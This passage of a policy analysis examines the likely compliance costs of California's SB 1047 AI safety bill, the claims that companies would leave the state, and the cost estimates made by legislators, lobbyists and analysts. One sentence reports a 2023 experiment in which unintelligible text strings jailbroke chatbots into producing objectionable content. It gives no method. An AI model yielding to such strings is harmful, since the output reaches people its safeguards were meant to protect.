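The 72-hour deadline worried Anthropic more. In July it asked for 15 days instead, fearing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. Zvi answered that 72 hours was standard for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The bill also limited the reporting duty to events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so reports should have been rare. But a developer would have needed staff who could recognise such an event and report it within 72 hours, and it would have paid for that readiness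 even in a year without incidents.

Opponents used their strongest language against the customer checks, which the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told Newsom on 6 September were "industry-killing". Much of the information that operators would have had to collect was routine, including names, means of payment and internet addresses. Few companies would rent out $139 million of computing, the cost of 10^26 operations at $2 a chip-hour, without knowing who the customer was and how they would pay.

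The operator also had the less routine task of assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and the bill set no period over which to count the compute. A customer that ran a popular chatbot for several years might therefore have triggered the checks without training anything. That would have been a nuisance, but it would not have threatened the industry's survival. Anthropic, which also wanted the section removed, argued in July that it duplicated existing federal requirements. If so, the checks would have added little cost while the federal rules lasted.

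### Would codifying a promise cost nothing?

Holding companies to their promises would have added little to their costs only if they were already keeping those promises and would have continued to do so without the bill.

Neither condition was certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval, The Markup reported. The episode suggests that a written procedure can fail when a company is in a hurry, though it happened before the White House commitments and so does not show that OpenAI broke them. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI should not be trusted to follow its own procedures once money and reputation were at stake.

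Wiener doubted that the promises would last. He said in legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. That uncertainty is a good reason to pass a law, but it weakens the claim that the law would be cheap. Compliance could have cost little in 2025 and much more under new managers who would otherwise have cut safety tests, though the law would also have been more useful then.

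The comparison with existing practice also applies only to companies that already had a safety framework. In its two letters, Anthropic did not name Meta among them. A developer without a framework would have had to build the whole system, so the same law could have cost Meta much more than Anthropic.

Even a company that kept all its voluntary commitments would have faced some added cost once they became legal duties. A voluntary policy can be loosely worded, and the company can correct it if it proves unclear, as Anthropic did at its first launch. SB 1047 would have required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and the company to follow it as written. Lawyers would have reviewed text that engineers had previously written for each other. The company could still have changed the protocol, but it would have had to publish any material change within 30 days. It would also have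 had to keep the protocol and test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

That could have made the protocols worse as well as more expensive, because a company that fears being sued for missing an ambitious target may promise less. Anthropic, however, expected that tying liability to the quality of a company's protocol would encourage companies to write effective ones.

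Delaying a release could have cost a developer more than the paperwork. If a model would earn $300 million a year, releasing it two weeks late postpones about $11.5 million of revenue, 23 times the $500,000 audit price on Manifold. But the bill did not require government approval before release, so it would have caused a delay only if the required work took longer than the work the company would have done anyway.

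### An illustration of the baseline

The figures below are assumptions meant to show how much existing spending matters, not estimates of what SB 1047 would have cost. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on compute for a covered model. Meeting all the law's requirements over the model's life costs either $5 million or $20 million, and the developer would have spent either 20% or 80% of that without the law.

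| Gross compliance cost | Share already being spent | Incremental cost | Incremental cost as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | $4 million | 2.7% |
| $5 million | 80% | $1 million | 0.7% |
| $20 million | 20% | $16 million | 10.7% |
| $20 million | 80% | $4 million | 2.7% |

The incremental cost ranges from $1 million to $16 million. Gross cost and existing spending each change the result by a factor of four. A $20 million programme at a careful company adds $4 million, the same as a $5 million programme at a careless one. An opponent could truthfully have cited the careful company's full $20 million as the cost of compliance, and a supporter the $4 million that the law added.

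The table also assumes that developers would have continued their existing spending without the bill. Under that assumption, the developer that already spends $4 million has an incremental cost of $1 million. If there was a 50% chance that competition would have led it to cut that $4 million entirely, its expected incremental cost is $1 million plus half of $4 million, or $3 million.

A better estimate would have started with the hours each duty required and subtracted the work developers were already doing. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an American Enterprise Institute post about other rules, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and experiments with asking chatbots to estimate the hours instead. For SB 1047, the large developers were in the best position to supply the missing numbers. Anthropic had applied its policy to two launches and could presumably have estimated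 the staff time each one took. Neither of its letters included that figure, and legislators had to choose between "feasible" and "burdensome" without it.

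## Would AI companies have left California?

Opponents of SB 1047 often predicted that AI companies would leave California, but never showed how many would go or how they had calculated the loss to the state. The economic study they circulated in August 2024 described the size of the industry but did not calculate what the bill would cost it. The prediction also assumed that a company could escape the bill by moving, which the bill's text left uncertain.

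### Who commissioned the study

In *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page set of slides dated 12 August 2024, the consulting firm Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047.

Encina did not name a client in the slides. They appeared on the website of the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a think tank for the state's business community and an affiliate of CalChamber, according to CalChamber's *Trillion-Dollar Tech and Innovation Sector Key to California Economic Success* (2024). CalChamber, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicised the slides in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, calling them "a recent analysis" without mentioning who had commissioned them.

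The foundation probably paid, though the evidence is circumstantial. A year earlier, Encina had studied two employment bills for the foundation, according to CalChamber's *Economic Analyses Assess Job Loss, Budget Impact of Job Killer Bills*.

A study done for an interested client can still be right, and the two earlier studies at least contained estimates. In one, on the arbitration bill SB 365, Encina assumed that the bill would delay employment disputes by a year or more and valued the average dispute at $306,856. It estimated that California would lose 4,600 to 18,300 jobs and $32.3 million to $129.2 million in state taxes. A reader who thinks the delay would be shorter can change that assumption and get a smaller loss.

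Encina did not estimate what a developer would spend to comply with SB 1047, how many companies the bill would cover, or what share of them would leave California. It wrote that the AI industry was "nascent" and that quantifying the loss was therefore "difficult".

Encina argued that the bill created uncertainty about liability, that California had more AI companies to lose than anywhere else, and that moving to existing centres in other American states would cost companies less than moving overseas. These points might explain why a company would consider moving, but they don't show that many would. Encina treated the departures as certain in its headline conclusion, but in the body of the slides it wrote only that relocation "could be attractive" and that the state "could lose out" on tax.

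### Checking the figures

Encina's largest employment figure was 111,259 jobs, with $24.0 billion in wages. Both numbers come from federal data for one industry code, which covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina called this an "AI-related industry" because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fall under it. A laboratory developing batteries or new alloys could also fall under it, and Encina did not estimate how many of the workers did work related to AI. In three places, it also printed the code with two digits swapped.

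The study's figure of $1.86 billion in state income tax is a rough estimate of what the same workers paid, about $16,700 each, assuming they all filed as single people. They were Californian researchers in many fields, and most of them would have had no reason to leave over an AI bill.

Encina also reported that California's capital gains tax revenue had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is 132%. The mistake understated the growth, so it did not help Encina's case, but CalChamber repeated it. The revenue came from all capital gains, and Encina acknowledged that AI companies had produced only a portion of it.

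On one slide, Encina reported that the Bay Area had 59% of American AI job postings in late 2023, but that all of California had only 15.31% over the year. The figures come from different data companies, which must have counted very different sets of jobs. Encina did not explain the gap, and CalChamber's article quoted only the 59% figure.

Bay Area AI startups raised $27.4 billion in 2023, 52.6% of the world total. This is a better sign of the region's importance, though it measures investment and not the companies' output or tax payments. Encina also counted 32 Californian companies among the 50 on a Forbes list. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom used the same count in his veto message and described the 50 as the world's largest AI companies. Encina described them as the "most promising privately-held" ones, a group that excludes Google and Meta, two of the developers most likely to have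 trained a covered model.

Encina based its claim that startups faced uncertainty entirely on the June interview with Midha, the Andreessen Horowitz partner. It quoted his questions about which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, although the California Legislature's 3 July text, then in print, counted only computing power at average cloud prices. NetChoice and its co-signers made a better version of the objection, accepting that the bill used cloud prices but arguing that the average was hard to find because large customers negotiate private discounts. That might have troubled a company spending close to $100 million, but few startups spent nearly that much.

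In discussing larger companies, Encina cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers found strings of unintelligible text that made several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, produce objectionable content. Encina inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that a model posed no unreasonable risk. The experiment is a good reason to doubt any guarantee of safety, but the July text required only reasonable assurance.

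### What an estimate would have needed

A simple estimate of the lost tax multiplies three numbers:

Expected yearly loss = probability that the law causes departures × share of the tax base that leaves × tax base

Companies that would have left California anyway don't count toward the cost of SB 1047. Opponents gave several figures for the state's tax base, but they did not estimate how likely the bill was to make companies leave or what share of the tax base would have left with them.

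Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that the bill would encourage companies to flee, "taking their tax revenue with them", but gave no figure. The group's founder, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in a San José Spotlight opinion article that tech companies and their staff paid the state more than $20 billion a year, and that measures restricting new AI businesses might drive innovation away. He did not name SB 1047 or estimate how much of the $20 billion was at risk.

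In June, the California Foundation for Commerce and Education (2024) published a much larger total of $55.9 billion, which included taxes from other activity that the tech sector supported. A narrower measure is the income tax that technology companies withhold from stock pay. *California Economy and Taxes*, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, later put this at more than $10 billion a year.

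The table applies two invented cases to each tax base. In the low case, the law has a 10% chance of causing companies to leave, and they would take 2% of the tax base with them. In the high case, the chance is 50% and the share is 30%.

| Tax base | Yearly amount | Expected loss, low case | Expected loss, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax from research workers, from Encina Advisors | $1.86 billion | $3.7 million | $279 million |
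| Withholding on stock pay, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office | $10 billion | $20 million | $1.5 billion |
| Tech taxes, from Kovacevich in San José Spotlight | $20 billion | $40 million | $3 billion |
| Tech and supported activity, from the California Foundation for Commerce and Education | $55.9 billion | $112 million | $8.4 billion |

The results differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so the size of the tax base is of very little use in estimating the loss. It would also make little sense to assume that a law that bound a handful of developers would eliminate 30% of all tech taxes. Suppose those developers and their staff paid 5% of the $20 billion, or $1 billion. A 10% chance of losing a fifth of that would mean an expected loss of $20 million a year.

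The only loss figure from the bill's opponents was about that size. In its September letter asking for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill risked costing the state "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue. It did not explain how it calculated the figure or what period the figure covered. If it meant $50 million a year, the loss would equal 2.7% of the income tax in Encina's study and less than 0.1% of the foundation's $55.9 billion. Either the Chamber did not expect substantial portions of the industry to leave, or it had not compared its figure with the study's.

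CalChamber's *Advocacy Return on Investment* (2025) lists members' claimed savings from bills that failed in 2024. It values the defeat of AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, at $4.5 billion, and includes one item worth only $2.5 million. SB 1047 is not on the list, as one would expect if CalChamber had no estimate for it, but the list is only a sample, so the omission proves little.

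The venture capital association NVCA (2024) made a more modest argument that deserves more weight. It told the legislature in August that California relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so "even a slight migration" of AI startups could hurt the state's revenue. A few founders and early employees can pay a great deal of tax when a company goes public, which average wages don't capture, so the state could have lost a lot of revenue even if very few companies moved. But NVCA expected companies to move because of the burden on small teams, and the bill's developer duties would not have applied to a small team that never trained a covered model.

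### Would moving have helped?

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered on 1 July that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it stopped doing business in California.

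Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule, and it was right about the wording. Both the July text and the California Legislature's enrolled text defined a developer as a "person" who performs the initial training of a covered model. Neither that definition nor the bill's definition of a person mentioned California. The bill did define critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", but that phrase concerns where the damage occurs rather than which developers have duties.

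Read literally, the bill could have applied to a developer in Paris with no Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz, however, expected it to regulate only conduct inside California, because courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm thought developers could therefore avoid the bill by moving out of the state. The literal reading is compatible with this argument, because the presumption matters most when a legislature has not specified how far a law extends.

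Even so, the presumption would not have exempted every company that left California. Some of the bill's duties applied before training, which a company could do in Texas. Others applied when it made a model available for commercial or public use, and a company selling access to people in Los Angeles would be doing that at least partly in California. A court might have enforced only this second group against a Texan company. It included the risk assessment, the safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the company would still have had to do much of the work of complying.

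A developer could have been reasonably sure of avoiding the bill's requirements only by training its model elsewhere and keeping it out of California. Wiener was therefore probably right about any company that wanted to keep its California customers, but he described the rule as if it were written in the bill.

The legislature could have settled the matter by adding a few words to SB 1047 to expressly cover companies that do business in California, as the state's privacy law and two of its climate disclosure laws do. The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the climate laws in court, partly because of their effects outside California. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed that part of the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. He found that one of the laws did not discriminate against out-of-state companies,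 because it imposed reporting duties on in-state and out-of-state companies alike if they did business in California. This is one trial judge's ruling on different laws, but it suggests that the rule Wiener described could have survived if the legislature had written it into the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states far more than it benefited California. Courts can strike down a state law for that reason under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court had made such challenges harder in a 2023 case about California's rules on the treatment of pigs raised for pork. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that the justices unanimously rejected a broad reading of the doctrine's limits on laws with effects in other states. The firm pointed out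 that a majority had still accepted weighing a law's burdens against its benefits.

In a later essay, a16z argued that state laws on model development were vulnerable partly because developers had few ways to reduce the costs. That argument is hard to reconcile with its 2024 warning about companies leaving California. If a developer could escape SB 1047 by moving to another state, it had at least one way to reduce the costs, though an expensive one.

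### The price of a move

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees and spends $50,000 on relocating each of them. The move costs $50 million, not counting the cost of losing employees who refuse to go. In the earlier illustration of compliance costs, the highest incremental cost was $16 million over the life of a model. At that rate, the developer would have to avoid compliance costs on more than three models for the move to pay for itself. A company that feared a large damages award or a long delay might be willing to spend more, but the move might not free it from the bill.

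A startup with 20 employees could move for $1 million on the same assumption, but it would have much less reason to. Like most companies that could move for so little, it would be very unlikely to train a covered model, so it would probably have no duties under the bill.

Opponents also made an argument that did not depend on the bill's scope. The Chamber told Newsom that regulating the development of technology would make California look hostile to innovation and send investment elsewhere. Founders can react to a state's reputation without reading its laws, and a new company can start in Austin without paying to move anyone. This might have been the most realistic way for California to lose AI businesses, but the Chamber's letter contained no survey or other evidence of how founders choose a location, which would have been needed to measure the effect. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology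 trade groups, predicted only that the bill would "inevitably" lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere, and many companies that consider this decide against it.

### Privacy law, Texas and Europe

Senator Wiener's main precedent was California's data privacy law. His office called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument" that the tech industry had also made about that law, "with that fear never materializing". The state remained the centre of the American tech industry, which is evidence against a mass departure. It is weaker evidence that the law drove nobody away, because Wiener had no estimate of how the industry would have grown without it. The privacy law's reach also depends on a company's business in California, so companies had less to gain by moving than they might have had under SB 1047, whose text was unclear on this point.

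He added that San Francisco had come "roaring back" after people in the industry declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. Andreessen Horowitz countered with figures from CompTIA, an IT trade association, showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023 and that both San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs since 2022. These are fair objections to the idea that California can't lose tech business, but they are less persuasive for AI, since the Bay Area's AI startups attracted more than half of the world's AI startup funding in 2023.

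The firm also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large facilities elsewhere.

- Tesla announced in 2021 that it would move its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin.
- The letter named HP, but the article it cited was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company. That company moved its headquarters to Houston to save costs and recruit staff, according to the article's headline.
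- Apple planned a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina, which was an expansion and not a departure.

These cases show that large companies will put jobs in other states when it suits them, but not that a safety law would make them do so. Two months before Encina's slides appeared, the same foundation had blamed the high cost of living, remote work and rising business costs for pushing companies out of California. SB 1047 could have added to business costs, but only for the companies it covered.

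The most recent example was in Europe, where Meta decided to withhold its multimodal models. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple as an example, but the headline it linked to was only that the company "may delay" some features.

In an August letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Zoe Lofgren described two risks, that companies might incorporate elsewhere and that they might not release their models in California. Her example, in which Meta kept a product out of Europe, supports only the second. If Meta had done the same in California, people there would have lost access to the model, but its engineers could have stayed in Menlo Park and continued to pay California income tax.

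## Did the state estimate the cost to developers?

California's legislature published estimates of SB 1047's cost to the state, including the cost of a day of courtroom time, but never estimated its cost to developers. One Assembly committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" without giving a figure. State law requires agencies to study the economic effects of expensive regulations, but doesn't require the legislature to do this for bills.

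### What the fiscal committees counted

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which debate its merits. SB 1047 went through two in each house. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to each house's appropriations committee, whose staff ask the affected agencies what they would need to spend. Senator Anthony Portantino, an earlier chair of the Senate appropriations committee, opened one hearing by reminding witnesses to address a bill's "fiscal aspects" and not reargue its merits, according to CalMatters' transcript. Private companies' compliance costs would presumably have been treated as part of the merits.

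The Senate and Assembly appropriations committees both put SB 1047 on the suspense file, where they hold bills with significant state costs and later decide on many at once. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the Senate committee's move to 6 May and the Assembly committee's to 7 August. Each committee passed the bill within ten days.

CalMatters reproduces the analyses that members received.

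| Cost | Senate Appropriations, May | Assembly Appropriations, August | Assembly floor analysis, later in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Over $7 million once and over $9 million a year, including CalCompute | $5 million to $10 million a year | "Unknown but potentially significant" |
| CalCompute | Included above | $7.5 million in the first year, then $7.4 million a year | Potentially significant, if the legislature funded it |
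| Attorney General's department | No figure | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year | "Unknown but potentially significant" |
| Developers | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The Senate figures came from the Department of Technology, which would have housed both the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute under the 30 April text. It expected to need 24 permanent staff, two temporary project managers and outside consultants. By August the Division was to be part of the Government Operations Agency, which made its own estimate. The Department of Technology would still have housed CalCompute, and planned to spend $6 million on consultants in the first year because private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times a state salary.

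Agencies' estimates can be hard to check. A year later, the Government Operations Agency could not break down its expected costs for a CalCompute report under SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The Senate committee's staff also estimated the public cost of the perjury penalty. Running a courtroom costs about $8,300 a day, so four two-day perjury trials would cost $66,400. Keeping someone in county jail costs about $29,000 a year, or $87,000 for a three-year sentence. The staff thought counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on jail. That would take at least three convictions a year, which is a lot for a law that would have covered a handful of companies.

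In both houses, the dollar figures were dropped before the final floor vote. The Senate committee's amendments of 16 May removed several of the Division's tasks, and the staff's revised note described the department's costs only as "significant". In the Assembly, the August amendments removed the Division from the bill, so the $5 million to $10 million estimate no longer applied. The floor analysis, published two days after the amended text, gave no new figure.

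Legislators could have used the August estimate to work out part of the cost to developers, because the July text still allowed the Division to charge developers fees to cover its reasonable costs. If five developers had split the whole $5 million to $10 million equally, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million a year, or two to four times the $500,000 audit price on Manifold. The committee's staff listed the amount as a cost to the state's General Fund and did not mention the fees.

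### "Not onerous"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to judging what developers would pay. Its staff wrote, in the introduction to their analysis for the 18 June hearing, that the bill had produced much "misconception" and that its requirements "are not onerous". The committee's entry on the bill's fiscal effect consisted of one line marking it "keyed fiscal", which meant that an appropriations committee would have to consider it.

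They argued that the bill affected only models with more than $100 million of compute. They added that its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures developers "already claim to implement". They also pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

The $100 million threshold determines which developers would pay, but not how much. It indirectly supports the staff's judgement, because a duty that cost $1 million to meet would be small next to $100 million of compute, but the staff did not give any cost to compare with the threshold. The limit on shutdowns mattered mainly to companies that published their models' weights. The staff's judgement therefore depended mostly on what developers were already doing, which makes it a claim about the cost the bill would add.

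The staff gave a reason to doubt that claim. They opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. The staff wrote that SB 1047 was meant to strengthen those obligations. If the obligations were as weak as the employees suggested, complying would have taken real work for at least some companies.

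The threshold also doesn't fully support the staff's assurance that the bill created no "exorbitant costs for startups", because a startup that trained a covered model would have had all the developer duties, though it might have found the cost tolerable. In the earlier illustration, the highest incremental cost was $16 million on a model with $150 million of compute, or about 11% of the compute cost. The staff did not define "exorbitant", and whether that amount qualifies depends on how much money the startup has left.

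The committee was also amending the bill to require third-party audits from 2028, and the staff did not estimate their cost. The staff wrote that "the devil will be in the details" and listed subjects on which Wiener had promised further changes, including enforcement, whistleblower protections and the bill's terminology. Any estimate made that week would have been out of date by the end of the summer, though the staff could have given a range for duties that were already fairly settled, such as writing the protocol.

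The committee replaced the wording of the shutdown duty's exception for open models after the California Chamber of Commerce complained about it. In a statement from the August floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the Chamber acknowledged that recent amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community" but still predicted "high compliance costs" because of regulatory uncertainty. Assembly Judiciary staff reported a similar warning from California Life Sciences, an industry group that wanted medical AI exempted from the shutdown duty, but neither group gave a figure.

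The floor analysis repeated the phrase "not onerous" a few paragraphs before the Chamber's warning. An Assembly member who read the whole document would have found two opposite opinions about compliance cost and nothing to help decide between them. The Chamber's statement was also partly out of date, because it still mentioned "potential criminal liability" after the August amendments had removed the perjury penalty.

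### The rule for regulations

California has different requirements for agencies that issue regulations. Under the state's Government Code, a regulation is "major" if its economic impact on California businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period. The agency must then publish a standardized regulatory impact assessment, which estimates the regulation's costs and benefits and compares it with alternatives.

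This rule might not have produced an estimate for SB 1047 even if the bill had become law. The enrolled text required the Government Operations Agency to write regulations on the compute thresholds and on audits. With five covered developers, those regulations would have had to cost each more than $10 million a year to exceed the $50 million threshold on costs alone.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on risk assessments and automated decisions easily passed it because they covered thousands of businesses. The risk-assessment rule applied to businesses that used personal information in ways that posed a significant risk to privacy, such as selling it. They had to explain why they used the information, weigh the risks against the benefits, and stop if the risks were greater. The automated-decision rule required businesses to tell consumers when software would make significant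 decisions about them, for example on loans, housing or jobs, and to let them opt out.

Economists from the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University prepared the assessment. Will Rinehart explained their method in March 2025 for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. After talking to people in the industry, the economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours for its risk assessments in the first year. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40. Multiplying that by 120 hours gave an estimated first-year cost of $6,768 per business.

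They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law would have to do the work, so they calculated three cases.

| Share of businesses affected | Number of businesses | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

The economists used the average of the three, $207 million, as their estimate. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much, or $31 million to $62 million.

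The estimators relied more on their own judgement for automated decisions. They assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of work from programmers earning $91.14 an hour, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810, and put the first-year cost at $835 million. Cybersecurity audits, which the same package of rules required, added $2 billion, and general updates to the privacy rules added $369 million. The first-year total was about $3.4 billion.

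Rinehart objected to averaging the three cases because he expected that every covered business would eventually have to comply. On that assumption, the risk assessments would cost $354 million in the first year instead of $207 million. He also pointed out that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders. At $148 an hour, the rate he found for a cybersecurity consultant, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

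Rinehart then asked three chatbots to estimate the hours. For the first year of risk assessments, the estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's ranged from 90 to 250. Rinehart took the results as a sign that the official figures were too low. The results are weak evidence of that, because the chatbots had no records of what any business had spent, and the bottom of ChatGPT's range was below the official 120 hours.

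A larger problem is that Rinehart's ten-year totals are about ten times too high. Using the state's figures and a 2% discount rate, he put the cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion. Those figures actually give a discounted total of about $450 million to $700 million. Even if businesses paid the full first-year cost of $207 million every year for ten years, they would spend only $2.07 billion. His totals for the automated-decision rule are too high by the same factor.

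Because the economists published their hours, wages and business counts, readers can find that mistake, and critics of the official estimate can change one assumption and recalculate. The privacy agency narrowed its rules in 2025 before adopting them, which reduced both the number of businesses affected and the expected cost. SB 1047 had no original cost estimate that anyone could have updated in this way after the August amendments.

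### Applying the method to a few large laboratories

Counting the firms would have been the easiest part of an estimate for SB 1047, though it was the hardest part of the privacy estimate, because a legislative analyst could have listed the likely developers by name. Estimating the hours of compliance work would have been harder, because few companies had ever done it.

The federal government estimated the reporting burden for a similar group of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed requiring companies with very large AI models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At the lawyers' wage in the California assessment, that comes to about $33,500 a year per company.

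Three business groups, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. According to AEI, Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, thought a company might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year, at least 17 times the $33,500. Her firm helps shops accept cryptocurrency and the rule was unlikely to apply to it, so her figure deserves little weight. Still, an official estimate can be far from what businesses expect, even for a duty as simple as answering a questionnaire.

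Official estimates generally have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burdens and found that 76 gave no dollar cost. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

An estimate based on hours of staff time would also have missed much of what SB 1047 might have cost. It would have covered the protocol, the yearly statement and the incident reports reasonably well, but not better security against sophisticated thieves, the compute needed for safety tests, or revenue lost to a delayed release. An assessment could have estimated these separately and given wide ranges, and legislators would still have learned which duties were likely to be expensive.

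### AB 1018 and the chatbots

In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots, this time to estimate the cost of AB 1018, which would have regulated automated systems that make or assist important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, credit and health care. Developers would have had to assess the systems' effects every year and, from 2030, submit to outside audits. Businesses that used the systems would have had to explain them to the people affected and offer appeals.

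He gave the July 2025 text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked each to estimate the hours of work and suitable wages. He then projected the costs over ten years. The results ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm, with most between $2 million and $6 million. The chatbots' answers differed on basic points. Grok's cost estimates were higher for users of automated systems than for developers, while the others' were higher for developers. Gemini listed 19 types of business that the bill might cover, and Claude listed 92.

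The ten-year figures are also hard to reconcile with the yearly ones. The highest first-year cost Rinehart reported for a developer was $132,000. A developer that paid that amount for four years and twice as much for the next six would spend about $2.1 million, a quarter of the $8.3 million. He may have repeated the tenfold error from his March article. If so, most firms would pay $200,000 to $600,000 over the decade.

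Rinehart's total for the whole economy ran from billions to low trillions of dollars, even if only 5% of the businesses in his count had to comply. He called the 5% a "blunt measure" and warned that his method included businesses the bill would not apply to. The exercise is useful mainly as a list of the tasks that compliance might involve. It can't establish what they would cost, because the figures are guesses by four chatbots working from the same text, not amounts from a company's accounts.

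Rinehart had also tried the method on New York's RAISE Act, which is closer to SB 1047 because it also covers frontier models. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a developer's first year, or about $108,000 to $283,000 at the lawyers' wage of $100.61 an hour. These figures again cover only staff time, not security, compute or delay.

The state's fiscal analysis of AB 1018 contained better evidence of compliance costs, because public bodies use automated systems and would have had to comply themselves. StateScoop reported that the University of California's health system expected to spend more than $40 million at the start and $24 million a year on audits, administration, training and changes to its systems. The State Controller's Office expected more than $1 million a year in staffing costs. The State Water Board thought the definition of an automated system might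 cover its Excel workbooks.

Public bodies may estimate high to get a larger budget or discourage a law they dislike, but each of these estimates came from an organisation that knew its own systems and staff. The legislature's fiscal process can show the cost of complying with a law only if the state must comply too. No state agency was likely to train a model covered by SB 1047, so the process produced no comparable estimate for that bill.

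### A ballot measure with fees

In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises the legislature on fiscal matters, reviewed a proposed ballot measure much stricter than SB 1047. The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission with power to certify frontier AI companies' safety plans, sometimes delay increases in their systems' capabilities, and fine a company up to 20% of its revenue from California. In a letter to the Attorney General, the LAO and the state's Director of Finance expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year (LAO, 2026).

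The companies would generally have paid for this through fees, yearly assessments and penalties. The letter therefore gives a partial estimate of the cost to companies, although it was meant to describe the effect on public budgets. If ten companies had split $30 million a year equally, each would have paid $3 million on top of its own compliance costs. Assessments based on revenue could have reached 0.5% of a company's revenue from California, or $10 million for a company that earned $2 billion there.

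The analysts were much less definite about what the companies would do. They wrote that companies might change their research or investment plans in California, which could affect tax revenue, but that "whether this would occur is uncertain". They did not estimate how much revenue might be lost. The measure would have applied only to companies that did substantial AI research and development in California, so a company could perhaps have avoided it by moving that work elsewhere. The measure therefore gave companies a clearer reason to leave than anything in SB 1047 did, though Encina Advisors had written in 2024 that moving to other states "could be attractive" to Californian companies.

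## Did cost arguments sink the bill?

Cost arguments failed to stop SB 1047 in the legislature, and polls that gave voters both sides' arguments found more support than opposition. Cost arguments may have mattered more to Governor Newsom, who said twelve days before his veto that he was worried about losing California's lead in AI. But he barely mentioned cost in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill would have covered only large, expensive models, leaving out small ones that might be just as dangerous.

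### From founders to Congress

On 21 June the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that more than 140 founders had signed Y Combinator's letter warning that the bill could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent. On 2 July the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–1. Wiener defended it at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July, but the firm's chief executive, Garry Tan, said afterwards that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

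Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter in June predicting a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, Fortune reported. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom, according to The American Prospect. Y Combinator had never formally lobbied in California before.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, made these arguments too in a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that the bill would endanger California's "innovation economy" and was not based on sound evidence, but she gave no estimate of the economic harm either. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off, although the bill's July text already required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

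Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He repeated that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California and rejected her complaint that it was moving too quickly. He had published an outline in September 2023, and the bill had since passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote.

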